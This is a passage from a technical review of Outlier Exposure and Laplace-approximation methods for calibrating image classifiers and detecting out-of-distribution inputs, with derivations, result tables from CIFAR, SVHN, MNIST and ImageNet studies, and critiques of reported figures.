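$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\sim\,\text{familiar}}\big[-\log q_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{outliers}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q_k(x)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary cross-entropy on labelled familiar images. The right-hand term is the same uniform-label loss that Roschewitz and colleagues used to fit a temperature, but here it updates every weight in the network.

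For images, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. At each fine-tuning step, draw a batch of labelled familiar images and a batch of outliers twice as large.
3. Average the loss within each batch, then add the outlier average to the familiar one with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.5.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this sum, and continue for 10 epochs, or passes through the familiar training set.

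Because each batch is averaged separately, doubling the number of outliers does not double their influence.

On an outlier, the derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $q_k - 1/K$. With three classes, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the derivatives are 0.51, −0.22 and −0.29. A training step therefore lowers the top logit and raises the other two. On a familiar image, the ordinary loss raises the correct logit and lowers the others. Both kinds of image pass through the same weights, so the network can reduce both losses only to the extent that it finds features that distinguish outliers from familiar images.

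The plant-disease study *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* fine-tunes its classifier this way, with a much smaller learning rate than in the original training. The study also tries adding a sixth output for outliers to its five classes. It restarts from ImageNet weights for that version, because adding a new class to a fine-tuned model disrupts the features the model has learned. Outlier Exposure avoids this problem by keeping the original outputs.

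### What the ideal network outputs

The loss has an exact minimum at each input, which shows what the network would learn with unlimited data and enough flexibility. At an input $x$, let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the density of familiar inputs, $p_{\text{out}}$ the density of training outliers, and $p_k$ the true probability of class $k$ if the input is familiar. The contribution of $x$ to the loss is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_{\text{in}}\,p_k + \frac{\lambda\, p_{\text{out}}}{K}\Big)\log q_k.$$

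A sum of the form $-\sum_k c_k \log q_k$, where the $q_k$ must add up to 1, is smallest when each $q_k$ is proportional to $c_k$. The coefficients here add up to $p_{\text{in}} + \lambda p_{\text{out}}$, and dividing by that total gives

$$q_k = w\,p_k + \frac{1-w}{K}, \qquad w = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}} + \lambda\, p_{\text{out}}}.$$

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove this result in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Here $w$ is the probability that the input is familiar when outliers are $\lambda$ times as common as familiar inputs. The ideal network mixes the true class probabilities $p_k$ with the uniform distribution, using weights $w$ and $1-w$. If $p$ is the largest of the $p_k$, the network's confidence is $wp + (1-w)/K$.

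The table shows the confidence for ten classes, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 and an unambiguous image, so that $p = 1$.

| Density of familiar inputs relative to outliers | $w$ | Ideal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| 10 times | 0.952 | 0.957 |
| Equal | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| One tenth | 0.167 | 0.250 |
| One hundredth | 0.020 | 0.118 |

Confidence thus tracks the density of familiar images relative to that of outliers. A strange-looking familiar image can keep a high confidence if outliers like it are even rarer, and an outlier that looks just like a familiar image will also get a high confidence.

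Where neither dataset has any examples, both densities are zero and $w$ is 0/0. The network's output there doesn't affect the loss, so it depends on how the network happens to generalise. This is why the choice of outliers matters so much, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that the training outliers should ideally cover every possible input. A ReLU network is also still a ReLU network after fine-tuning, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies unless training on outliers has made two rows of the final affine map identical.

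### When the rescaled confidence is right

Even the ideal network gives a pure outlier a confidence of $1/K$. Putting the ideal confidence into the formula that Hendrycks and colleagues use to move this floor to zero gives

$$\frac{q - 1/K}{1 - 1/K} = w\,\frac{p - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}.$$

The network's answer is right with probability $wp$, because the input must be familiar and the predicted class must then be the true one. For unambiguous images, $p = 1$, so this probability and the rescaled confidence both equal $w$, and the rescaled confidence is correct.

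For ambiguous images, the network's confidence is too low by $w(1-p)/(K-1)$. With $w = 1$ and $p = 0.7$, the confidence is 0.67 in a ten-class network, about 3 percentage points too low, and 0.40 in a two-class network, 30 points too low. The formula is therefore a poor choice for two-class problems with uncertain labels.

All this assumes that $w$ is the right probability for the inputs that the network will meet. Suppose that in use there are $r$ outliers for every familiar input, with density $p_{\text{use}}$. The true probability that an input is familiar is then

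$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}} + r\,p_{\text{use}}}.$$

This equals $w$ everywhere only if $\lambda = r$ and the training outliers follow the same distribution as those met in use. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) interprets $\lambda$ this way, as the ratio of outliers to familiar inputs at test time. The usual value of 0.5 would then mean one outlier for every two familiar inputs. Researchers generally choose $\lambda$ for the results it gives, so a match with the real ratio would be a coincidence.

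A wrong ratio can be corrected if the right one, $r$, is known, by multiplying the odds $w/(1-w)$ by $\lambda/r$. For example, when the two densities are equal at an input, $w$ is 0.667 and the odds are 2. If only one outlier arrives for every hundred familiar inputs, the corrected odds are $2 \times 50 = 100$ and the confidence should be 0.99. This correction doesn't work when the outliers are of a different kind from those used in training, because the network has then learned the wrong density ratio.

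### The calibration experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one fine-tuned using Outlier Exposure. They fitted a temperature for both networks on held-out familiar images and included outliers from new sources in the test data. The table gives the RMS calibration error in percentage points.

| Network | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling only | 19.4 | 17.8 |
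| Outlier Exposure and temperature scaling | 9.3 | 6.7 |

Outlier Exposure roughly halved the error. Rescaling then removed more than a quarter of the remaining error, but when applied to the ordinary network it removed only about 8%. This difference is expected, because rescaling lowers an outlier's confidence from 0.15 to 0.06 but only from 0.72 to 0.69. The formula is therefore useful only once training has brought outliers close to the minimum possible confidence.

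The comparison somewhat favours Outlier Exposure, because the ordinary network's temperature was fitted without any outliers. Fitting it with outliers would probably have narrowed the gap, but is unlikely to have closed it, since Shao and colleagues fitted the temperature on a calibration set full of outliers and still saw errors of 7 to 14 points.

Outlier detection also improved. With the threshold set to catch 95% of outliers, the share of CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged as outliers fell from 35% to about 10%.

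The sizes of the calibration errors are less certain than their ranking, because the mix of test data is unclear. The paper describes equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, but this is inconsistent with its results on SVHN. There, the fine-tuned network separated the two groups almost perfectly, and its mean absolute calibration error before rescaling was 2.4 points. SVHN also has ten classes, so the network's confidence on every outlier is at least 0.10, and its answer is always wrong. Given this separation, hardly any outliers share a bin with familiar images, so the two groups' errors cannot cancel. If outliers made up half the test set, that half would be at least 10 points overconfident, and the total error could not be much below 5 points.

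If the test used one outlier for every five familiar images, the minimum error would be 1.7 points, so a result of 2.4 would be possible. That ratio also fits the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's error better. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's public code repository, *outlier exposure*, includes code for the calibration experiments, so readers who need the absolute figures can check the ratio there. The ranking of the two networks is probably the same at either ratio, since both faced the same test.

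Another set of figures in the paper looks like a mistake. An appendix compares fine-tuning with training from scratch on familiar images and outliers together. Training from scratch lowered the CIFAR-10 false positive rate from 9.50% to 6.15%, and the classification error from 5.3% to 4.3%. The appendix then gives the same two numbers, 9.50% and 6.15%, as the networks' RMS calibration errors. Two different measures are very unlikely to match to two decimal places for both networks, and the main experiment gives the fine-tuned network a calibration error of 9.3%. The appendix's calibration figures are almost certainly a copying error and should not be cited, though its detection result may well be sound.

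A later paper, *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020), reuses the test with 5,000 familiar images and 5,000 outliers, so the proportions are clear. For CIFAR-10 networks, however, the outliers come from STL-10, and nine of STL-10's ten classes are also CIFAR-10 classes. The test therefore counts a correctly recognised STL-10 ship as an error, which rewards a network for being unsure about ships.

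### The cost on familiar images

Augustin and colleagues trained ordinary networks and Outlier Exposure networks, and fitted each one's temperature to minimise its ECE. The table shows how the results changed from the ordinary network to the one trained with outliers. The test outliers came from datasets not used in training.

| Familiar data | Accuracy (%) | ECE on familiar images (points) | Mean confidence on outliers (%) | AUROC (%) |
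|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.2 → 96.4 | 1.0 → 2.9 | 62.0 → 31.9 | 94.2 → 96.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 → 81.4 | 1.2 → 7.2 | 51.1 → 21.8 | 84.0 → 91.9 |
| SVHN | 97.3 → 97.6 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 61.5 → 16.3 | 96.9 → 99.6 |

After fine-tuning on outliers, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration on familiar images got worse on both CIFAR datasets. On CIFAR-100, calibration error rose sixfold. On a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.6 to 1.8 points.

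The formula for the ideal output suggests why. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the ideal network behaves as though a third of all inputs were outliers. On a test set with no outliers, the right confidence is $p$, and $wp + (1-w)/K$ is lower than that wherever the two densities overlap. Suppose a ten-class network is right 95% of the time, and a tenth of the familiar images lie where outliers are equally dense. The ideal confidence on those images is 0.67, which is 28 points too low, and an error of that size on a tenth of the data is enough to produce an ECE of 2.8. A single temperature cannot correct this, because raising confidence on the overlapping images would make the network overconfident on the rest.

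The harm to calibration should then depend on how much the outliers resemble the familiar images, and the results in the table are consistent with this. The outliers for all three datasets were small web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, which look nothing like house numbers, and calibration on SVHN did not suffer. The CIFAR images, however, came from that same collection. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed them from the outlier set, but this would leave other photographs of cats and trucks in it. Training a network to be unsure about those photographs also lowers its confidence on the cats and trucks in CIFAR. The repository now offers a cleaned subset of 300,000 images that excludes all CIFAR classes.

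On CIFAR-10, the network's confidence on outliers still averaged 32%, well above the ideal of 10% for pure outliers, so what it learned from one collection carried over only partly to others. On an even mix of outliers and familiar images, outliers with that average confidence would contribute about 16 points of calibration error if none shared a bin with familiar images. That is a large error, but about half of what the ordinary network's 62% would contribute. Augustin and colleagues also tested calibration on a mix that was half outliers, and the networks trained with outliers did far better than the ordinary ones. Which network is better calibrated therefore depends on how many outliers turn up.

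### Other objectives that learn the same ratio

Some methods train on the same outliers with a different loss. Bitterwolf and colleagues derived the ideal output for several of these methods to compare how well they rank inputs. Their formulas are also useful for calibration, because they show which method yields $wp$, the true chance of a correct answer.

With an extra class for outliers, the ideal network gives each known class $k$ a probability of $w p_k$ and the extra class $1-w$. The largest known-class probability is exactly $wp$, with no floor and no need for rescaling. A network with a separate familiar-or-outlier output, trained together with the classifier, learns $w$ and $p$ separately, and multiplying them gives the same result. Both methods still depend on $\lambda$ and on the outliers, as Outlier Exposure does.

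Energy fine-tuning instead trains the network to have low energy on familiar images and high energy on outliers, between two chosen levels. At the optimum, the energy encodes $w$, but the softmax probabilities are $p_k$, as in an ordinary classifier. The network may therefore detect outliers well through its energy, but the ideal solution does not lower its softmax confidence on them, so users who look only at the confidence would miss the benefit.

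For detecting outliers, $w$ alone is the best score if the test outliers match the training ones. Confidence is a worse score because it also depends on $p$. A photograph halfway between a cat and a dog has $w = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, so its ideal Outlier Exposure confidence is 0.50. An input that is equally likely to be an outlier or a clear photograph of a cat has $w = 0.5$ and $p = 1$, so its ideal confidence is 0.55. The second input gets the higher confidence, although a detector should rank it as more likely to be an outlier. Both values are still about right as confidences, since each answer has an even chance of being correct.

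Bitterwolf and colleagues found small differences between methods when they trained networks with OpenImages photographs as outliers. The table gives the average percentage of test outliers that passed a threshold accepting 95% of familiar images. The average covers seven collections of outliers for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including noise, house numbers and classroom scenes.

| Method | CIFAR-10 network: average | CIFAR-10 network: CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100 network: average | CIFAR-100 network: CIFAR-10 images |
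|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.0 | 60.4 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Outlier Exposure | 15.2 | 54.1 | 35.0 | 84.6 |
| Extra class ($wp$) | 16.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 | 84.5 |
| Separate outlier output ($wp$) | 16.0 | 58.8 | 33.0 | 82.7 |
| Energy fine-tuning | 18.6 | 65.6 | 35.9 | 92.8 |

The averages make every method look better than it is. The CIFAR-10 network with Outlier Exposure accepted none of the noise images or classroom scenes, but 54% of the CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-100 network was slightly worse at rejecting CIFAR-10 images after training with outliers. The formulas predict similar rankings and the experiments found them, so the choice of loss seems to matter less for detection than the data. The experiment did not measure calibration, where the extra class has a theoretical advantage.

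In the same experiment, a classifier's softmax confidence became better at detecting outliers when the classifier shared its features with an outlier detector, even though the classifier's own loss did not include outliers. On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers it accepted fell from 53% to 29%. This fits the idea that ordinary training discards information about unfamiliar images and that training on outliers restores some of it. On CIFAR-100, though, the share barely changed (67.6% to 67.2%), so better features are not enough without a loss that lowers confidence on outliers.

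### Holding average confidence at training accuracy

The underconfidence on familiar images invites a counterweight. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, started from two constraints. Average confidence on familiar images should equal the training accuracy $A_{\text{tr}}$, and confidence on every outlier should equal $1/K$. Solving that problem exactly is too hard, so they turned the constraints into penalties:

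$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[-\log q_y\big] + \lambda_1\Big(A_{\text{tr}} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\max_k q_k\big]\Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_{\text{outliers}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big|\frac{1}{K} - q_k\Big|.$$

The network first trains on the ordinary loss until it reaches a desired accuracy, which becomes $A_{\text{tr}}$, and then fine-tunes on the full loss. Using the full loss from the start slows learning, because an untrained network has low accuracy and the $\lambda_1$ penalty would hold its confidence at that level.

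An earlier version of the $\lambda_2$ penalty acted only on the largest probability for each outlier. Lowering that probability raised another, which became the largest at the next pass and had to be lowered too. Penalising all $K$ probabilities at once stopped this cycle.

Papadopoulos and colleagues report better outlier detection than ordinary Outlier Exposure, but their loss has weaknesses as a calibration method. The $\lambda_1$ penalty uses training accuracy as the target for average confidence. For a large network, training accuracy may be near 100% while accuracy on new images is 95%, which makes the target about 5 points too high. This is also why a temperature should not be fitted on training images. The penalty also constrains only the average confidence. If accuracy is 90% on both halves of the images, a network that gives one half a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.8 has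 a penalty of zero.

Replacing cross-entropy with absolute differences changes the ideal output too. Leave the $\lambda_1$ penalty aside, average the $\lambda_2$ penalty over the outliers, and take an unambiguous input with correct-class probability $q$. The absolute differences then add up to $2(q - 1/K)$, so the loss at that input is $-p_{\text{in}}\log q + 2\lambda_2\, p_{\text{out}}\,(q - 1/K)$. It is lowest at

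$$q = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{2\lambda_2\, p_{\text{out}}},$$

cut off at 1 above and $1/K$ below. With $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, the ideal confidence reaches 1 as soon as familiar inputs are as dense as outliers. Outlier Exposure would give 0.70 there, and if there were one outlier for every two familiar inputs the correct value would be 0.67. With ten classes, the ideal confidence drops to 0.10 once familiar inputs are a tenth as dense. Such a steep change may help to separate the two groups, but the output no longer estimates the probability of a correct answer.

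### Learned labels for outliers

Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, object to the uniform label itself. If a network's classes are cat, dog and truck, a school bus is an outlier, but it resembles a truck more than a cat. A uniform label erases that relation. Their method instead takes the network's own logits $z$ for the outlier, softens them with a temperature $T$, and uses the result as the label:

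$$\text{label} = \text{softmax}(z/T), \qquad 1 \le T \le 10.$$

The loss pulls the network's output on the outlier towards this label, and pulls the label itself towards uniform. In the main version, the network learns the temperature $T$ together with its weights. Another version alternates between updating $T$ and updating the weights. The temperature is used only to make labels during training.

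For logits of 4, 2 and 1 and a $T$ of 4, the label is 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. The network's current probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so with the label held fixed, the pull on the top logit is 0.36, compared with 0.51 for a uniform label. Each step brings the logits closer together, which also evens out the next label. On an outlier unlike any familiar image, this continues until all the logits are equal, as with Outlier Exposure. Compared with a uniform label, the softened label mainly weakens the pull, which matters where outliers and familiar images overlap. In the ten-class example with equal densities, holding $T$ at 4.5 would raise the balance point from 0.70 to about 0.73.

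The table compares ordinary training, Outlier Exposure and the main version of the new method, all on an 18-layer network with softmax confidence as the score. It shows the percentage of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Near outliers resemble the familiar classes, and far outliers are images such as digits and textures.

| Familiar data | Outliers | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Learned labels |
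|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2 | 19.8 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8 | 30.7 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Near | 54.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Far | 35.4 | 35.2 | 33.1 |

Learned labels beat uniform ones in every row, mostly by about 2 points. Accuracy on familiar images stayed within a point of the accuracy from ordinary training. The improvements in the abstract are slightly larger in some settings because they are based on the better of the two versions each time.

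Wan and colleagues explain the improvement by arguing that uniform labels limit the gap in confidence between familiar images and outliers. This explanation is less convincing than the improvement itself, because uniform labels already target $1/K$, the lowest confidence possible, and no other label could widen the gap by lowering confidence on the training outliers. Any benefit must come from higher confidence on familiar images or from better transfer to new outliers.

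As a control, they also gave outliers random labels, which carry no information about similarity. If each class is equally likely, the loss on a random label equals the Outlier Exposure loss on average. Yet on CIFAR-100, networks trained with random hard labels let through 51.2% of far outliers and those trained with random soft labels let through 50.2%, compared with 54.8% for uniform labels. On CIFAR-10, random labels did worse than uniform ones. Differences of 3 or 4 points may therefore be due to chance or a side effect of noisier training, and only the drop to 46.1% on CIFAR-100 clearly stands out.

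Wan and colleagues measured detection and accuracy but not calibration error. In theory, the softer labels should leave confidence on overlapping outliers a little higher than Outlier Exposure does, which would improve calibration on familiar images but worsen it on outliers.

### Results beyond small images

The ImageNet results in that table are discouraging for the whole approach. Outlier Exposure cut the share of accepted near outliers by more than half on CIFAR-10, but by only 2 points on 200 ImageNet classes, even though the network trained with photographs from the other 800. It barely changed the share of far outliers accepted at the threshold, and AUROC on them fell from 90.1% to 88.2%. This is an old difficulty. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues report in *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* that the inventors of Outlier Exposure could not get it to work on full-size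 images with all thousand ImageNet classes.

Some of the success on CIFAR may also come from the similarity between the training and test outliers. The training outliers and part of the near-outlier test set both came from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of shrunken ImageNet photographs, though their classes differed. On CIFAR-100, results improved by 24 points for near outliers but only 4 for far ones.

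Another variant, Mixture Outlier Exposure, interpolates between a familiar image and an outlier to give the network training examples from the space between them. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mixes logits instead. In the tests by Wan and colleagues, blending images did worse than plain Outlier Exposure on all three datasets. The CIFAR-10 network trained on blended images accepted 51% of near outliers, slightly more than an ordinary network.

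*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compares an ordinary 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with one trained with Tiny ImageNet outliers. The outlier-trained network was better at detecting most collections of unknown classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs. Its accuracy on shifted images of known classes was more than 10% lower.

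## Tuning uncertainty over the weights with outliers

Outlier Exposure still produces a single set of weights, and a ReLU network with fixed weights can assign nearly 100% confidence to its predictions far from its training data. Another approach treats the weights as uncertain. Many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on inputs unlike it, so averaging those predictions lowers confidence on such inputs.

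With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits, so that difference can serve as a single logit. Suppose an outlier's logit is 5 under one setting of the weights and −1 under another. The probabilities of the first class are then 0.99 and 0.27, which average 0.63. A single network with the average logit, 2, would give that class a probability of 0.88.

### Averaging over a Gaussian

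A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution $q(\theta)$ over its weights, usually a Gaussian, instead of one fixed value for each. Its prediction is the average over all possible settings $\theta$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, q(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Under a Gaussian $q$, the logit of an input also follows a Gaussian, at least approximately, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. For two classes, the averaged probability is then close to $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where

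$$z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,v}}.$$

A larger variance brings $z$ closer to zero and the confidence closer to one half. Since $z$ has the same sign as $m$, the predicted class stays the same. If $m = 2$ and $v = 4$, the confidence is 0.777, compared with 0.881 without averaging. With more than two classes, researchers often draw many sets of logits at random and average the softmax outputs.

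### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation gets the Gaussian from a network that someone has already trained. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets the spread from the curvature of the loss around them. The cheapest version treats only the last layer as uncertain:

1. Train the network in the usual way.
2. Run the training set through it and compute $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the total cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights.
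3. Compute the covariance of those weights, $\Sigma = (H + I/\sigma_0^2)^{-1}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ is the spread that the weights would have without any data.
4. For a new input with final-layer features $\phi$, compute $m = \mu^\top\phi$ and $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$, where $\mu$ holds the trained last-layer weights, and apply the formula for $z$.

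In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, the variance of the weights is $\sigma_0^2/(1+h\sigma_0^2)$. The variance is small where $h$ is large, which happens when the training data constrain the weights tightly, and it stays at $\sigma_0^2$ where the data provide no information and $h$ is zero. An outlier therefore gets a large $v$ if its features point in a direction that the features of familiar images rarely take. An outlier with the same final-layer features as a familiar image gets the same $m$ and $v$, so the last-layer version cannot correct for this overlap in features.

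Kristiadi and colleagues needed 23 seconds to fit the last-layer version on CIFAR-10. Predicting the test set then took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 100 to 151 for versions that treat every layer as uncertain. *Laplace Redux*, a 2021 review and software library, found that the Laplace approximation performs about as well as other ways of approximating the distribution over the weights, typically with much less computation.

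### Confidence levels off below 1

Far along a ray from the origin, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to the distance, and so do $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$. At $\delta$ times the original distance, ignoring constant terms, the example has $m = 2\delta$ and $v = 4\delta^2$, which gives

$$z = \frac{2\delta}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,4\delta^2}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi/2}} \approx 1.60.$$

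The confidence tends to 0.83, whereas without the averaging it would tend to 1. For the last-layer version with two classes, the theorem of Kristiadi and colleagues puts an upper limit on the far-away value of $|z|$:

$$\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. They proved a similar limit for Gaussians over all the layers.

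The limit in the theorem can still be too high to be useful in practice. With $v = 0.04$ instead of 4 in the example, the confidence would level off at 0.9999999. Confidence can also be higher for a remote input than for a familiar one. In the example, it rises from 0.777 at the data to 0.83 far away, so a threshold that accepts the familiar input also accepts the remote one.

### Why the prior variance needs outliers

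The prior variance $\sigma_0^2$ controls how much the averaging changes the predictions. When $\sigma_0^2$ is zero, the Gaussian shrinks to a point and the predictions are those of the ordinary network. As $\sigma_0^2$ grows, confidence falls on every input, though by different amounts.

Suppose a familiar image and an outlier both have feature vectors of length 1. The familiar image has a logit of 4, and its features point in a direction with curvature 1. The outlier has a logit of 3, and its features point in a direction with curvature 0.01.

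| Prior variance | Confidence on the familiar image | Confidence on the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no averaging) | 0.982 | 0.953 |
| 0.1 | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| 10 | 0.969 | 0.803 |
| 1,000 | 0.967 | 0.621 |

Researchers commonly choose $\sigma_0^2$ by maximising the likelihood of familiar validation data. In this example, that likelihood was nearly the same for prior variances of 10 and 1,000, although the choice matters a great deal for the outlier. If the network is slightly underconfident on familiar images, the likelihood will be highest with no averaging at all.

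Always choosing a very large prior variance is not safe either. In a two-class network, a training example to which the network gives probability $p$ contributes curvature in proportion to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. A very confident network can therefore have little curvature even in familiar directions, so a large prior variance lowers its confidence on familiar images too.

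Kristiadi and colleagues balance the two by choosing the $\sigma_0^2$ that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{entropy}\big[p(y \mid \tilde{x}_i)\big],$$

where the $x_i$ are familiar validation inputs with labels $y_i$ and the $\tilde{x}_i$ are outliers. Entropy measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability and is highest for a uniform one, so subtracting it rewards uncertainty on outliers. They set $\lambda$ to 0.25 and used images of uniform noise as the outliers.

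Tuning the prior variance with outliers resembles fitting a temperature with them, since both methods tune one number. But a temperature divides every logit by the same amount, while the prior variance's effect on each input depends on the direction of that input's features.

The curvature matters as well as the width. When Kristiadi and colleagues replaced the Laplace covariance with equal variance in every direction and tuned it with the same objective, confidence still levelled off far from the training data but no longer followed the data's shape nearby.

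### Results of tuning one number

The table gives mean confidence in percent. The scaled noise inputs are uniform noise images with every pixel multiplied by 2,000, so they are no longer valid images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
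| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 61.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 99.5 | 99.4 | 5.9 | 37.1 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 82.3 | 87.6 | 70.2 | 58.7 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version lowered confidence on scaled noise from 98.7% to 17.4%, close to the minimum of 10%. On MNIST, the same method left confidence at 99.9%. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the variances were too small there, perhaps because of the architecture and training procedure, which would make the limit that confidence approaches far from the training data very high. The theorem covers only two classes, but even for two it would allow confidence to stay this high.

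The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on familiar images fell from 97.1% to 92.8%. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) reports an error of 5.6% for an ordinary network trained by the same recipe. If accuracy was about the same here, the network went from roughly 3 points overconfident on average to 2 points underconfident, and the all-layer version would be about 8 points underconfident.

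Confidence on familiar images fell much more in the two-class experiments, which used the two classes in each dataset that are hardest to tell apart. On scaled noise, the CIFAR-10 network's confidence dropped from 98.9% to 50.6%, close to the ideal 50%. But its confidence on familiar images also dropped, from 96.3% to 76.4%, and the MNIST network's dropped from 99.9% to 79.4%. Since the method leaves two-class predictions unchanged and digit classifiers make few mistakes, the MNIST network must have ended up badly underconfident.

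Real outliers became only slightly easier to detect. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from house numbers rose from 95.8% to 96.4%, although confidence on the house numbers fell by 17 points. As with calibrators fitted on outliers, lower confidence improved calibration on outliers more than it improved detection.

The paper's ECE figures should be read with caution. It gives the ordinary MNIST network an ECE of 6.7 points, but ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the gap between average confidence and 100%. With the 0.5% error that Meinke and Hein report and an average confidence of 99.2%, the limit is 1.3 points. Perhaps the calculation weighted all bins equally, regardless of how many predictions each held. Later papers by the same group also report surprisingly large values for MNIST, so the group's ECE figures are suitable for rough comparisons at most.

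### Training the Bayesian network on outliers

Tuning the prior variance does not change the features, and the theorem concerns only inputs very far away. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2022), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, suspected that Bayesian networks detected ordinary outliers less well than Outlier Exposure simply because they had not trained on any. They tried four ways of adding outliers to the training data:

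- **None class.** The network gets an extra class, and every outlier has that class as its label.
- **Soft labels.** Every label is a list of probabilities, uniform for an outlier. The network's output sets the centre of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over such lists, and training makes the labels likely under it.
- **Mixed labels.** Familiar images keep the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and only the outliers use the Dirichlet distribution.
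- **Outlier Exposure likelihood.** Each outlier enters the dataset $K$ times, once with every possible label. Up to a constant factor, this reproduces the Outlier Exposure loss as an ordinary likelihood.

The soft-label method has a numerical problem because the Dirichlet formula takes the logarithm of each label probability, and an ordinary label gives every wrong class a probability of zero. The labels therefore need smoothing, and accuracy fell even with smoothing. The mixed version avoids the problem because a uniform label contains no zeros.

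After training with one of these losses, Kristiadi and colleagues fitted a Laplace approximation over all the layers and included the outliers when computing the curvature. The training outliers were shrunken ImageNet photographs. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, averaged over six test collections.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
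|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.7 | 22.4 | 52.4 | 81.0 |
| Outlier Exposure, fixed weights | 5.4 | 2.1 | 22.8 | 54.0 |
| Laplace, no outliers | 19.4 | 17.1 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Laplace, none class | 6.6 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Laplace, soft labels | 2.2 | 1.0 | 38.5 | 60.9 |
| Laplace, mixed labels | 5.5 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 52.5 |
| Laplace, Outlier Exposure likelihood | 5.4 | 1.1 | 23.3 | 53.9 |

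Without outliers, the Laplace approximation did no better than the ordinary network on either CIFAR dataset. With the Outlier Exposure likelihood, it did about as well as Outlier Exposure with fixed weights. Nearly all of the improvement in detection therefore came from the outliers rather than from averaging over the weights. The none class did best on the CIFAR datasets, but the comparison includes no none-class network with fixed weights, so it is unclear whether averaging helped there.

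Adding a none class also helped other kinds of averaging. For an ensemble on CIFAR-10, the share of accepted outliers fell from 32.3% to 17.0%, the study's lowest figure for that dataset. For a method that draws whole sets of weights by a guided random walk, the share fell from 60.3% to 25.0%.

Most of the methods reduce accuracy on familiar images only slightly. With the none class, the Laplace network's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.0% on CIFAR-10, but soft labels lowered it from 76.6% to 72.3% on CIFAR-100.

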